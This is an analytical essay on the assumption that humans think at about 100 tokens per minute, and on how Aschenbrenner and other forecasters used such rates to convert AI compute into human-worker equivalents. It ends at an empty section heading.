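# Converting AI tokens into human working hours: the assumption that people think at 100 tokens per minute

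## What the figure is for, and how Aschenbrenner used it

One hundred tokens per minute is an estimate of how fast a person thinks, measured in the units of text that AI language models read and write. Forecasters use it to convert the output of a stock of AI chips into an equivalent number of human workers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people, proposed the figure in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He calculated that the chips in service by about 2027 could do the thinking of perhaps 100 million AI researchers working day and night.

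The calculation is part of an argument about AI improving AI. A leading laboratory in 2024 had a few hundred researchers and engineers. If AI systems could do the same job, the laboratory could use its chips to run them on its own research. The speed-up would depend partly on how many extra researchers those chips were equivalent to. Chip capacity is measured in operations per second, so estimating that number requires choosing a way to convert operations into researchers.

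### Tokens, throughput and the formula

A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word or part of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English is about three quarters of a word, so 100 tokens are about 75 words. OpenAI counts the tokens a model reads (input) separately from those it writes (output). Many recent models write a long stretch of reasoning before the visible answer, and OpenAI bills that hidden text as output too.

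Inference means running a trained model. The model writes one token after another, and the same chips can run many copies of it at once. Serial speed is how fast a single copy writes, and token throughput is how many tokens all the copies write together in a given time. The two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the open model Kimi K2.6. Throughput rose as more users shared the rack, up to about 870 at a time. Beyond that, extra users slowed everyone's answers without raising throughput.

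The conversion itself is one division:

human-equivalents = token throughput ÷ human token rate

If a person thinks at 6,000 tokens an hour, a data centre that writes 6 million tokens an hour counts as 1,000 human-equivalents. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that compares several estimates of this kind, instead divides the available computing power by the amount that one human-level system needs. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had made such an estimate for GPT-4. He assumed that the chips that trained the model could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and that each token required about 10¹² operations, which gives 3 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second per person, six times Aschenbrenner's rate, that made 300,000 human-equivalents. Aschenbrenner based his estimate on money rather than operations.

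### From chips to 100 million researchers

Aschenbrenner gives the full calculation in a footnote to his essay. He expected tens of millions of "A100 equivalents", meaning hardware with the computing power of that many A100s, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. He put the cost of each at about $1 an hour. He then used the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI had released in late 2023, which was about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, or 33,000 tokens per dollar. Multiplying the three numbers gives "one trillion tokens/ hour". The footnote doesn't give an exact number of chips, but it takes 30 million to reach a trillion.

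A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour. Dividing one trillion tokens an hour by 6,000 gives the equivalent of 167 million people. Aschenbrenner rounds this up to 200 million, then halves it to leave chips free for experiments, which gives the 100 million in his main text. Without the rounding, the result would be 83 million.

The calculation reduces to a price per hour of thought. At $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, the 6,000 tokens that represent a human hour cost 18 cents. A chip that rents for a dollar an hour is therefore equivalent to between five and six people, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total. That total is imprecise because "tens of millions" of chips covers a wide range. Before halving, 10 million chips would give 56 million human-equivalents, and 90 million would give 500 million.

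The chip count has held up well as a forecast, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, after its fleet roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years. The H100 does about three times as much arithmetic as its predecessor, the A100, so this is about 5 million A100-equivalents. If growth continued at the same pace, OpenAI alone would have more than 80 million by the end of 2027.

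### Price as a stand-in for throughput

Aschenbrenner had no measurement of how many tokens an A100 produces. He assumed that a dollar of chip time yields as many tokens as OpenAI sells for a dollar. This assumption is exactly right only if OpenAI charges what the chips cost. If OpenAI earns a margin, the chips produce more tokens than he estimated, and if it sells at a loss, they produce fewer.

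The footnote uses only the price of output tokens. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-4 Turbo listed $0.03 per 1,000 output tokens and $0.01 per 1,000 input tokens, and an AI agent at work reads much more than it writes. Epoch AI takes eight input tokens per output token as the general case, and 25 or 128 for agents. At eight to one, 1,000 output tokens and the accompanying input would cost 11 cents, which would reduce the 167 million human-equivalents to about 45 million. At 25 to one, the figure would fall to 18 million. Discounts for input that the model has already processed would make the correction smaller, but it would still be large.

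An estimate based on hardware, by contrast, suggests that the throughput Aschenbrenner assumed was not too high. Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all 3.4 million sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. It estimated 500 million to 20 billion a second, depending on how much text the model has to keep in context, after accounting for the work of reading the input. That is 1.8 trillion to 72 trillion tokens an hour, so even the lowest figure exceeds his one trillion. The chips can do roughly as much 16-bit arithmetic as 27 million A100s, which makes the fleet close to the size he had in mind. A model that can do a researcher's whole job may be bigger and slower than Kimi K2.6, but his shortcut of using prices still seems to have done little harm to his estimate.

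### A flat cost per token

The footnote uses the price of a 2023 model, but the forecast concerns AI researchers of around 2027. Aschenbrenner therefore had to assume that the price per token of the best available model would stay about the same as models improved. He had some evidence for this. GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the cost.

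He also used scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, to argue that the cost per token could stay flat as models grow. Suppose that effective compute, which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows 10,000-fold. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result on how to split a training budget between a larger model and more data, model size grows with the square root of effective compute. The model would therefore be 100 times larger, and each token would cost 100 times more to produce. But Aschenbrenner estimates that about half of the growth, counted in powers of ten, comes from better algorithms, which is a factor of about 100. If the same improvements make inference 100 times cheaper, the cost per token doesn't change. He concedes that gains in training carry over to inference "often, but not always". *Counting AGIs*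 describes the flat cost as a more aggressive assumption than Davidson's, under which the cost per token rises as models grow.

### What a token is worth

The division also assumes that an AI system does an hour of human work in 6,000 tokens. Aschenbrenner recognized that future systems would spend more tokens on thinking, and held that the rate of 100 tokens a minute already accounted for this. That is true only if a token of machine text gets as much done as a token of human thought. *Counting AGIs* makes this a separate term, "capabilities per token". A value of 1 leaves the calculation unchanged. At 0.1, the system needs ten times as many tokens for the same work, so the number of human-equivalents falls to a tenth. *Counting AGIs* considers values down to 0.0001. Real systems have often used far more than 6,000 tokens on tasks that take a person an hour.

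Aschenbrenner offers no study or measurement for the human rate of 100 tokens per minute. He calls it "just a rough order of magnitude estimate, e.g. consider your internal monologue", and adds that the exact numbers "don't matter that much, beyond a simple plausibility demonstration". These hedges are fair for his purpose, which was to show that automated researchers would vastly outnumber a laboratory's few hundred people. That gap is so wide that a tenfold error in the rate changes little. The same error could change the answer to a narrower question, such as whether a given data centre could replace a given department.

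Aschenbrenner had already used the same rate for another purpose. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the preceding essay in the series, he asks the reader to think of each GPT-4 token as a word of internal monologue, and gives a table that translates the length of a model's reasoning into the time a person would spend on a problem. (A token is only three quarters of a word, so 100 tokens a minute is a monologue of 75 words a minute.) The table assumes a 40-hour week. Its rows agree with the rate:

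| Working time | Tokens in Aschenbrenner's table | Tokens at 100 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | hundreds | 300 for three minutes |
| Half an hour | thousands | 3,000 |
| Half a workday | tens of thousands | 24,000 |
| A workweek | hundreds of thousands | 240,000 |
| Multiple months | millions | 3.1 million for three months |

The agreement between the two calculations shows only that Aschenbrenner was consistent, because both use the same guess of 100 tokens a minute. Each row of the table spans a factor of ten, so a rate of 50 or 300 tokens a minute would also fit most rows.

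### Day and night, or eight hours

Each human-equivalent in Aschenbrenner's footnote works around the clock. He compares the fleet to human researchers working "day and night", and each researcher would get through 144,000 tokens in 24 hours. A person who works eight hours a day gets through 48,000. So 100 million round-the-clock equivalents do the work of 300 million people working eight hours every day, or 420 million if those people take weekends off and work 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

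*Counting AGIs* takes this factor of three from Davidson and treats it as a multiplier to apply at the end. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) instead builds the working day into the division. One of its two estimates divides the tokens GPT-5 produces in a day by the 240,000 tokens it assumes a person processes in eight hours, based on a human rate about five times Aschenbrenner's. Either method works, but multiplying Epoch AI's result by three would count the AI's extra working hours twice. At 100 tokens a minute, Epoch AI's method converts Aschenbrenner's 24 trillion tokens a day into 500 million workers, three times his 167 million.

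### Trading copies for speed

The same chips can run fewer copies of a model at a higher serial speed. Aschenbrenner relies on a rule from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote in *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023) that chips running k³ parallel copies can instead run one copy k² times faster.

Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* derives the tradeoff between a model's speed and the number of copies that can run at once. To produce a token, a model performs many matrix multiplications. Engineers can cut each matrix into square blocks, give each block to a different chip, and process a batch of texts together. If the side of each block and the size of the batch both shrink by a factor of k, each chip has k³ times less arithmetic to do. But it spends more of its time waiting for data and runs at 1/k of its capacity, so it finishes only k² times sooner.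 The smaller blocks also need k² times as many chips, and the batch those chips process together has k times fewer texts. A fixed number of chips can therefore run k³ times fewer copies, each k² times faster, so total throughput is k times lower. The rule holds until fixed memory and network delays, a microsecond or two per multiplication, begin to dominate the running time.

Steinhardt thought the method would work for values of k² up to at least 100. Aschenbrenner's footnote reports this as "k of 100 or more", which would mean a speed-up of 10,000 times, but the error doesn't affect his calculation because he uses k = 5, which is within Steinhardt's range. Aschenbrenner starts from copies that think at 5 times human speed, based on GPT-4 at its release. This is consistent with his rate of 100 tokens a minute, since Steinhardt had measured GPT-4 at 370 words a minute, or about 490 tokens,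 in April 2023. A further speed-up of k², or 25 times, gives 125 times human speed, which Aschenbrenner rounds to 100. He says this would leave 1 million copies.

The figure of 1 million copies is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. Human-equivalents are copies multiplied by serial speed, so 100 million of them at 5 times human speed are 20 million copies. Dividing by 125 leaves 160,000 copies, each at 125 times human speed. Together they make 20 million human-equivalents, a fifth of the original number, as the rule requires. To end up with 1 million copies, the trade has to begin with 125 million, which at 5 times human speed would be 625 million human-equivalents. Aschenbrenner doesn't state his starting number, but it looks as though he read the 100 million as a count of copies and then credited each with a fivefold speed that the 100 million already included. If so, his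 fast workforce is five or six times too large.

Steinhardt's own example does include the loss of throughput, since 1.8 million years of work at 5 times human speed become 360,000 at 125 times. However, Steinhardt says those 360,000 years of work would be finished in three days, when the same chips, running 1/125 as many copies, would need 2.4 months. The safe procedure, used in *Counting AGIs*, is to divide total throughput by the human rate and leave serial speed out of the head count. Serial speed still affects how soon a single long project is finished.

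In the main text, Aschenbrenner goes on to predict 100 million automated researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, which would be 10 billion human-equivalents. Running fewer copies at higher speed doesn't change the total, so a fleet that started with 100 million human-equivalents couldn't reach 10 billion that way. The prediction depends on a separate forecast that the automated researchers would soon find algorithms that run 10 or 100 times faster, and only a 100-fold speedup would be enough.

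## Choosing a human rate: evidence from inner speech, reading and typing

Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute is close to the bottom of the range that forecasters have used. In his 2023 estimate for GPT-4, Tom Davidson gave the human rate as 10 words a second (800 tokens a minute) in an interview and as 10 tokens a second (600 a minute) in writing. *Counting AGIs* uses the 800, assumes that Davidson was rounding, and describes his rate as a reasonable overestimate of everything a person writes, says and thinks. Overestimating is cautious here because a higher human rate gives fewer human-equivalents.

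*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, implies the same 10 words a second. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expected a leading company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, at "50x human thinking speed (500 words per second)". Dividing 500 by 50 gives the human speed. At Aschenbrenner's rate, the same copies would work at 400 times human speed.

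Epoch AI chose a rate of 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, for human thought. It used thought because people think much more than they speak or write, so a count of spoken or written words would be too low. But it describes no measurement behind the 380, and researchers have found much lower average speeds for reading and inner speech.

*Counting AGIs* adds two benchmarks from measured behaviour, typing at 52 words a minute and reading at 238. With four tokens to every three words, the rates compare as follows:

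| Rate | As stated | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, in *Counting AGIs* | 52 words a minute | 69 |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 tokens a minute | 100 |
| Reading, in *Counting AGIs* | 238 words a minute | 317 |
| Epoch AI | 380 words a minute | 507 |
| Davidson | 10 tokens or 10 words a second | 600 or 800 |
| Dean | 10 words a second (implied) | 800 |

### Typing and reading speeds

The typing figure is close to the average of 51 words a minute in a study described in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection*, though a small fraction of people in it reached 120 or more. Karat and colleagues found in 1999 that average computer users copied text at 32.5 words a minute but composed their own at 19, which is 25 tokens a minute. People who are composing presumably spend much of the extra time on thoughts they never type, so typing speed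 works better as a floor for the human token rate than as an estimate of it.

The reading figure has the most research behind it. It comes from a review by Marc Brysbaert, a psychologist at Ghent University, who combined almost 200 studies from the past century. *Most comprehensive review to date finds the average person's reading speed* (Warren, 2019) reports that his average was well below the often-cited 300 words a minute.

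Reading speed measures how fast a person takes in words that someone else has written. For a language model, those words would be input tokens, whereas Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour are all output. A forecaster who includes reading in the human rate should also count the AI's input tokens.

### The pace of inner speech

In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016) asked 20 adults, with an average age of 24, to produce sentences silently and aloud, saying the first thing that came to mind, and to time themselves. Silent sentences were slightly but significantly faster, which fitted the hypothesis that speaking aloud takes longer because the mouth has to move. Netsell and colleagues cautioned that self-timing still needed checking against physical measurements. Another experiment with a similar method found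 no significant difference on average, with some people faster silently and others faster aloud.

An online essay, *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, converts syllables per second from an experiment on expanded inner speech, apparently this one, into about 260 words, or nearly 350 tokens, a minute. This is probably a burst speed. If silent speech is only slightly faster than speech aloud, the participants must have spoken aloud at nearly 260 words a minute too. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a review of how fast people process information, gives only 160 words a minute as the recommended pace for narrating a talk. When people time short sentences one by one, they leave out most of the pauses in ordinary speech.

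Aschenbrenner's rate of 75 words a minute is less than half the pace of narration, and few people would recognize it as the speed at which they talk to themselves. The rate is easier to defend as an average that includes the time when people aren't talking to themselves.

His only evidence was the reader's own inner monologue, and people may be poor judges of its pace. In *Pace of Inner Speech* (2006), a blog post, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes that participants in the psychologist Russell Hurlburt's studies usually reported inner speech at the same speed as speaking aloud. But a woman the two men interviewed together called her inner speech "speeded", though "without being rushed". Schwitzgebel began to wonder whether most people just assume that the two speeds match.

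*Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes a man who told himself, "What a jerk! I hope I never see that idiot again!" in the time it took him to slam a book shut. It seemed to him that he was speaking at a normal pace. If the slam took half a second, those 11 words went by at about 1,300 words a minute. Hurlburt and colleagues call this physically impossible but experientially natural. It is hard to know how long the inner speech actually took, and the man's feeling of a normal pace isn't enough to establish it.

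Inner speech can also leave words out, which psychologists call condensed inner speech. One woman in the same research, driving past a restaurant she had never noticed, said only "Thai food!" to herself. She understood it as a welcome discovery, which would take a full sentence to write down. Netsell and colleagues timed expanded inner speech, which runs in full sentences. For condensed speech, the token rate depends on whether one counts the words a person says or the words needed to state the thought.

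### How much of the day people talk to themselves

*What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space* quotes the psychologist Bernard Baars, who claimed that inner speech "goes on all the time", and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thought that people couldn't go a minute without it. Hurlburt's method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, gives a much lower estimate. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random, and they note what they were experiencing just before each beep. Within 24 hours, researchers interview them in detail about those experiences.

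The interviews matter because first reports are unreliable. A participant may begin with "I was saying to myself that" and, after a few questions, be unsure whether the thought involved any words. Hurlburt and colleagues think that studies without this training overstate how often people speak inwardly.

In the most representative of these studies, Heavey and Hurlburt selected 30 students from a group of 407 to cover the full range of psychological symptoms. Each student gave about ten samples. Inner speech was present in 26% of the samples, but the share for individual students ranged from zero to 75%. Across these students and 21 people from another study, the average share was 23% and the median 20%. In a separate case, one woman had inner speech in 17 of 18 samples.

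These figures allow a rough check on Aschenbrenner's rate. As an illustration, suppose a person's inner speech runs at 260 words a minute for 23% of waking time:

260 words × 1.33 tokens per word × 0.23 ≈ 80 tokens a minute

*How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* does the same multiplication for a 16-hour day and gets 76,000 tokens, or about 79 a minute. That is close to 100, but the speed of inner speech and the share of time it fills could both easily be different. At the narration pace of 160 words a minute, the rate falls to about 50 tokens a minute. If Baars is right that inner speech never stops, it rises to nearly 350.

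The essay's main estimate is higher still, mostly because it also counts the words a person reads, hears and says. For someone whose work involves a lot of language and who talks inwardly 40% of the time, the estimate is 381,000 tokens a day. Over 16 waking hours, that is about 400 a minute, five times the figure for inner speech alone.

### Ten bits a second

Measurements of human performance provide evidence that doesn't depend on introspection. Zheng and Meister, biologists at Caltech, reviewed such measurements going back most of a century and concluded that people process information at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They estimate a rate from the number of different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task.

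"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses a fast typist as its main example, at 120 words a minute. With five characters to a word, that is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Tasks without typing give similar results. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits, or nearly 12 a second. The record holder for memorizing binary digits managed 1,467 in five minutes, about 5 bits a second, and the record for memorizing a shuffled pack of cards is equivalent to about 18 bits a second.

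Again as an illustration, these rates convert into tokens if a token is four characters long and each character carries one bit:

10 bits a second × 60 seconds ÷ 4 bits per token = 150 tokens a minute

Converting the typist's bit rate to tokens adds almost no new evidence. Zheng and Meister converted words to bits by assuming one bit per character, and the conversion to tokens reverses that assumption, so it returns the original typing speed of 120 words a minute. That speed equals 160 tokens a minute at four tokens to three words, and the small gap between this and the converted figure comes from rounding. The memory and puzzle records are independent of typing, and they convert to between 75 and 270 tokens a minute.

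Other estimates in the same review would give a much higher rate. It lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, or 420 to 675 tokens a minute. It also lists understanding spoken English at 13 bits a second, and speech across 17 languages at 39. People don't talk three times as fast as they can listen, so these last two estimates probably assign different amounts of information to each word, and a conversion that assumes one bit per character can't be right for both.

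The figure of 10 bits per second also measures something narrower than thinking. *Thinking Slowly*, Caltech's account of the study, describes it as the speed at which humans think. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on devices that connect brains to computers, defines it more carefully, as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can eliminate each second. In typing, the figure reflects which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. By this measure, if a programmer considers four fixes for a bug and types a fifth, only the fifth counts, whereas a reasoning model that writes out all five uses tokens on each of them.

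### Why agreement near 100 is weak evidence

The estimates of 80 and 150 tokens per minute support Aschenbrenner's 100 less strongly than they seem to, because equally reasonable inputs give anything from 50 to several hundred. Someone who preferred Epoch AI's 500 could cite the rows for reading or speech to support that figure.

The inner-speech calculation also leaves out thinking without words. Heavey et al. (2019) list five common kinds of inner experience. Inner speech, mental images, feelings, attention to sensations, and thoughts without words or images each appear in roughly a quarter or more of samples, and a person can have several at once. An engineer picturing how two parts fit together is working, but adds no tokens to the 80. There is no accepted way to convert a mental image into tokens, and the number could well be large, since describing a diagram in words often takes a long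 time.

People also differ too much for one rate to describe them. Five of the 30 students, and six of the 21 people in the second study, had no inner speech in any of their samples. Ten samples are too few to show that a person never talks inwardly, because someone who does so a tenth of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of showing none. Researchers dispute whether anyone lacks inner speech completely. *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, a commentary on a 2024 study by Nedergaard and Lupyan, accepts their finding that people who report little inner speech do worse on a test of verbal memory and are slower and less accurate at judging rhymes, but rejects their conclusion that some people have none. People with the least inner speech still think, but the calculation would give them a rate near zero.

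A peak rate can also be much higher than an average over a day. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* cites recordings of 2,197 people, who spoke an average of 12,792 words a day. Over 16 waking hours that is 18 tokens a minute, although a person speaking at the narration pace produces more than 200. Epoch AI applies its 380 words a minute to every minute of an eight-hour day, with no allowance for pauses. The 80 tokens a minute includes pauses, but it averages over all of waking life, including time spent watching television. Aschenbrenner's calculation needs a rate for a researcher at work, and neither figure measures that. If office workers read for 4.7 hours a day, as the essay assumes, reading at 260 words a minute would by itself come to about 200 tokens for each minute of an eight-hour day.

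### A convention, like horsepower

Forecasters could reply that the rate only has to be fixed, not accurate. James Watt set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds of work a minute to compare steam engines with the horses they would replace. Few horses can sustain that for a whole working day, but the unit survived because a 200-horsepower engine is twice as powerful as a 100-horsepower one, whatever a horse can do. A fixed rate of 100 tokens a minute would work in the same way for comparing two companies' chips, or one company's chips from year to year, because the ratio between two fleets is the same at any human rate.

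The reply is right for that purpose if everyone uses the same rate. At present they don't, and moving from 100 tokens a minute to 800 would cut Aschenbrenner's 167 million human-equivalents to 21 million. A convention also can't support a comparison with real people, which depends on how fast they actually think, just as a farmer replacing horses would need to know how much those horses could pull.

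Horsepower also has the advantage that a foot-pound is the same amount of work whether a horse or an engine does it, and engineers can measure the work of either. The amount of work a model does per token varies between models, so two fleets with the same number of human-equivalents can get very different amounts done.

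## Measuring the tokens AI spends on an hour of human work

A forecaster can measure how many tokens an AI system uses to do an hour of human work instead of guessing how fast people think. People and the system do the same tasks, and the forecaster divides the tokens the system used by the hours the people took. The result, called the task token cost, replaces the 6,000 tokens an hour in Aschenbrenner's division. For GPT-5 on software tasks in 2025, it was at least 16 times higher than that.

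Many of the timed tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It describes each model by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

### Epoch AI's count of digital workers

Epoch AI used such tasks in its 2025 estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It began by estimating the supply of tokens in two ways. First, it estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, with about 480,000 of them running models rather than training them. Chips running a model use only 5% to 30% of their capacity, so those 480,000 could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

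The other method was to count messages. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion a day, which at 4,000 tokens each came to 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI added a quarter for customers who reach the models through their own software, bringing the total to 20 trillion. A mixture of the two methods had a median of 19 trillion. For comparison, Google had reported 980 trillion tokens for July 2025, more than 30 trillion a day, though that figure may include text its models read.

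Epoch AI then needed the number of tokens in a working day. Its thinking speed of 380 words a minute gave 240,000. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day came to between 800,000 and 8 million. The table adds Aschenbrenner's rate for comparison:

| Basis | Tokens per human hour | Eight-hour workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
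|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 100 a minute | 6,000 | 400 million |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed | 30,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, low end | 100,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high end | 1 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined its two approaches into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the thinking-speed figure seems to have raised it very little. Epoch AI kept that figure because software tasks may be unrepresentative. For example, GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use at the assumed thinking speed.

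At $10 per million output tokens, the tokens for an hour's worth of debugging cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an hour of a software engineer's time.

Chip time gives a rough cross-check. Spread over 480,000 H100-equivalents, 19 trillion tokens a day is about 1.6 million per chip-hour. At METR's rates of token use on tasks, that is enough for 1.6 to 16 hours of human work. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimated that half an hour on one H100 equalled an hour of expert labour on tasks that models could already solve. That is two human hours per chip-hour, near the bottom of the range.

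### Whether tokens rise with human time

Epoch AI multiplied the tokens for an hour of work by eight to get the tokens for a working day, which assumes that a model's tokens increase in proportion to the time people need. Andrea Gregor de Varda, a neuroscientist at MIT, and colleagues tested a related idea in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people, and counted the tokens the models wrote while working towards an answer. According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic, one of seven types of problem, took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens. Puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids took the most of both.

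*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with human times at 0.57 on average within a type of problem and 0.97 across the seven types. It also describes an objection by Vankov and colleagues, who found that a model wrote long passages even for "2 + 2" and suspected a learned habit of wordiness. Hu and Wang's own experiments are evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. In two open models, harder arithmetic produced more tokens than easier arithmetic in 47 of 48 comparisons. The correlation with human times also stayed about the same at low, medium and high effort settings, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic.

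Longer problems also take people longer to read, which could by itself produce a correlation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested for this on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Response times rose with the length of the text (a correlation of 0.67), but the link between tokens and human time remained clear for the open model GPT-OSS-120B after the researchers controlled for length.

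None of these correlations gives an exchange rate between tokens and human time. Hu and Wang, like the abductive-reasoning study, correlated the logarithms of tokens and time, which can correlate perfectly even when the number of tokens per minute changes. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens on a problem that takes people 10 seconds, 10,000 on one that takes 100 seconds, and 100 times as many again for each further tenfold increase in time. The correlation would be perfect, but the rate would rise from 600 tokens per minute on the first problem to 6,000 on the second. So a model can consistently use more tokens on problems that take people longer without using a fixed number of tokens per human minute.

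*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allows a rough rate. It studies how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured the difficulty of questions from 43 benchmarks by the time a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper, and by the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, needs. They measured the human times for some benchmarks and had an AI model estimate them for others. For the token counts, they used o3-mini's shortest successful attempt out of eight at each question.

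GPT-5.5, answering with no written reasoning, got half the questions right when they were hard enough to take a person about three minutes, or o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. That works out to 500 tokens a minute, almost exactly the thinking speed Epoch AI had assumed. The match is probably a coincidence. Taking the best of eight attempts makes the token count low, the researchers dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, and the count leaves out the reading and retrying that make up much of an agent's work.

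The comparison also shows that the token count depends heavily on the model. On questions where o3-mini used 1,500 reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 used none and still answered correctly half the time.

### What a token count includes

Most of what a reasoning model writes never reaches the user, so counting only visible answers would miss it. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens, and more than 99% in several runs. Companies also report this hidden text differently. On the same financial look-up questions, *FinRetrieval* (2026) recorded a median of about 75,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude models, 28,000 for OpenAI's and 9,000 for Google's, and attributed the gap to these reporting differences.

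Input matters even more for agents, because an agent usually rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and writes 2,000 tokens at each. It writes 100,000 tokens in total but reads about 2.5 million tokens of its own earlier work, counting repeats. Epoch AI treats reading as a separate stage, in which the chips run the whole input through the model and store intermediate results for the writing stage.

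In its digital-worker estimate, Epoch AI doesn't specify whether the 100,000 to 1 million tokens GPT-5 uses per hour of human work include input, though it prices them all as output. If they include input, the cost of $1 to $10 per human hour is too high. The estimate of 2.4 million to 24 million workers would also be too low, because it divides output tokens by a total that includes input tokens.

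The count should also include failed attempts. If an agent uses 300,000 tokens on each attempt and succeeds half the time, a finished task takes 600,000 tokens on average, provided that somebody can tell the successes from the failures. If a person has to check each attempt, that takes up some of the human time the agent was supposed to save.

The software around a model can change the token count as much as the model itself does. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC puzzles in which the official set-up deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. When testers let the model keep its reasoning, and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and its output tokens fell by a factor of six.

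Models of different sizes also need different amounts of computing per token. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes a 2026 estimate that chips shipped through 2027 have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Converting these running copies into human equivalents would still require knowing how long each copy takes to do an hour of human work.

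Finally, the number of tokens per human hour depends on the task. Suppose a translator spends an hour on 400 words. A model that translates them directly writes about 530 tokens, less than a tenth of Aschenbrenner's 6,000. Debugging that would take a person an hour took GPT-5 at least 100,000 tokens. A forecast for a whole occupation needs an average over its tasks, weighted by the hours people spend on each.

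### Dollars per human hour

Measuring in dollars solves some of these problems, since companies charge less for input than for output and usually more for tokens from larger models. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart of spending against time horizon to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. The models' lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

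The hourly cost rose steeply with the length of the task. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human wage, and still failed half the time. Ord warned that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of an older one, o1, so their costs could be several times too high. But a wrong price per token would raise both GPT-5 figures by the same factor, so the ninefold difference between them would remain. If that difference is real, multiplying an hour's tokens by eight badly underestimates the tokens needed for a single eight-hour task.

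But Ord's method probably exaggerates the rise. METR calculates a model's time horizon from its results on tasks of many lengths. A budget that raises the horizon to two hours may do so partly by letting the model succeed at much longer tasks, so dividing the budget by two hours gives too high an hourly rate. METR also tries to find the best a model can do at any cost, and Ord notes that it often keeps spending long after the results have stopped improving, whereas someone paying for the work would stop sooner.

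Dollar figures for research work have to include the cost of experiments, which a token count leaves out. METR (2026) set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to chips and used them wastefully.

### Fast tokens and fast thinking

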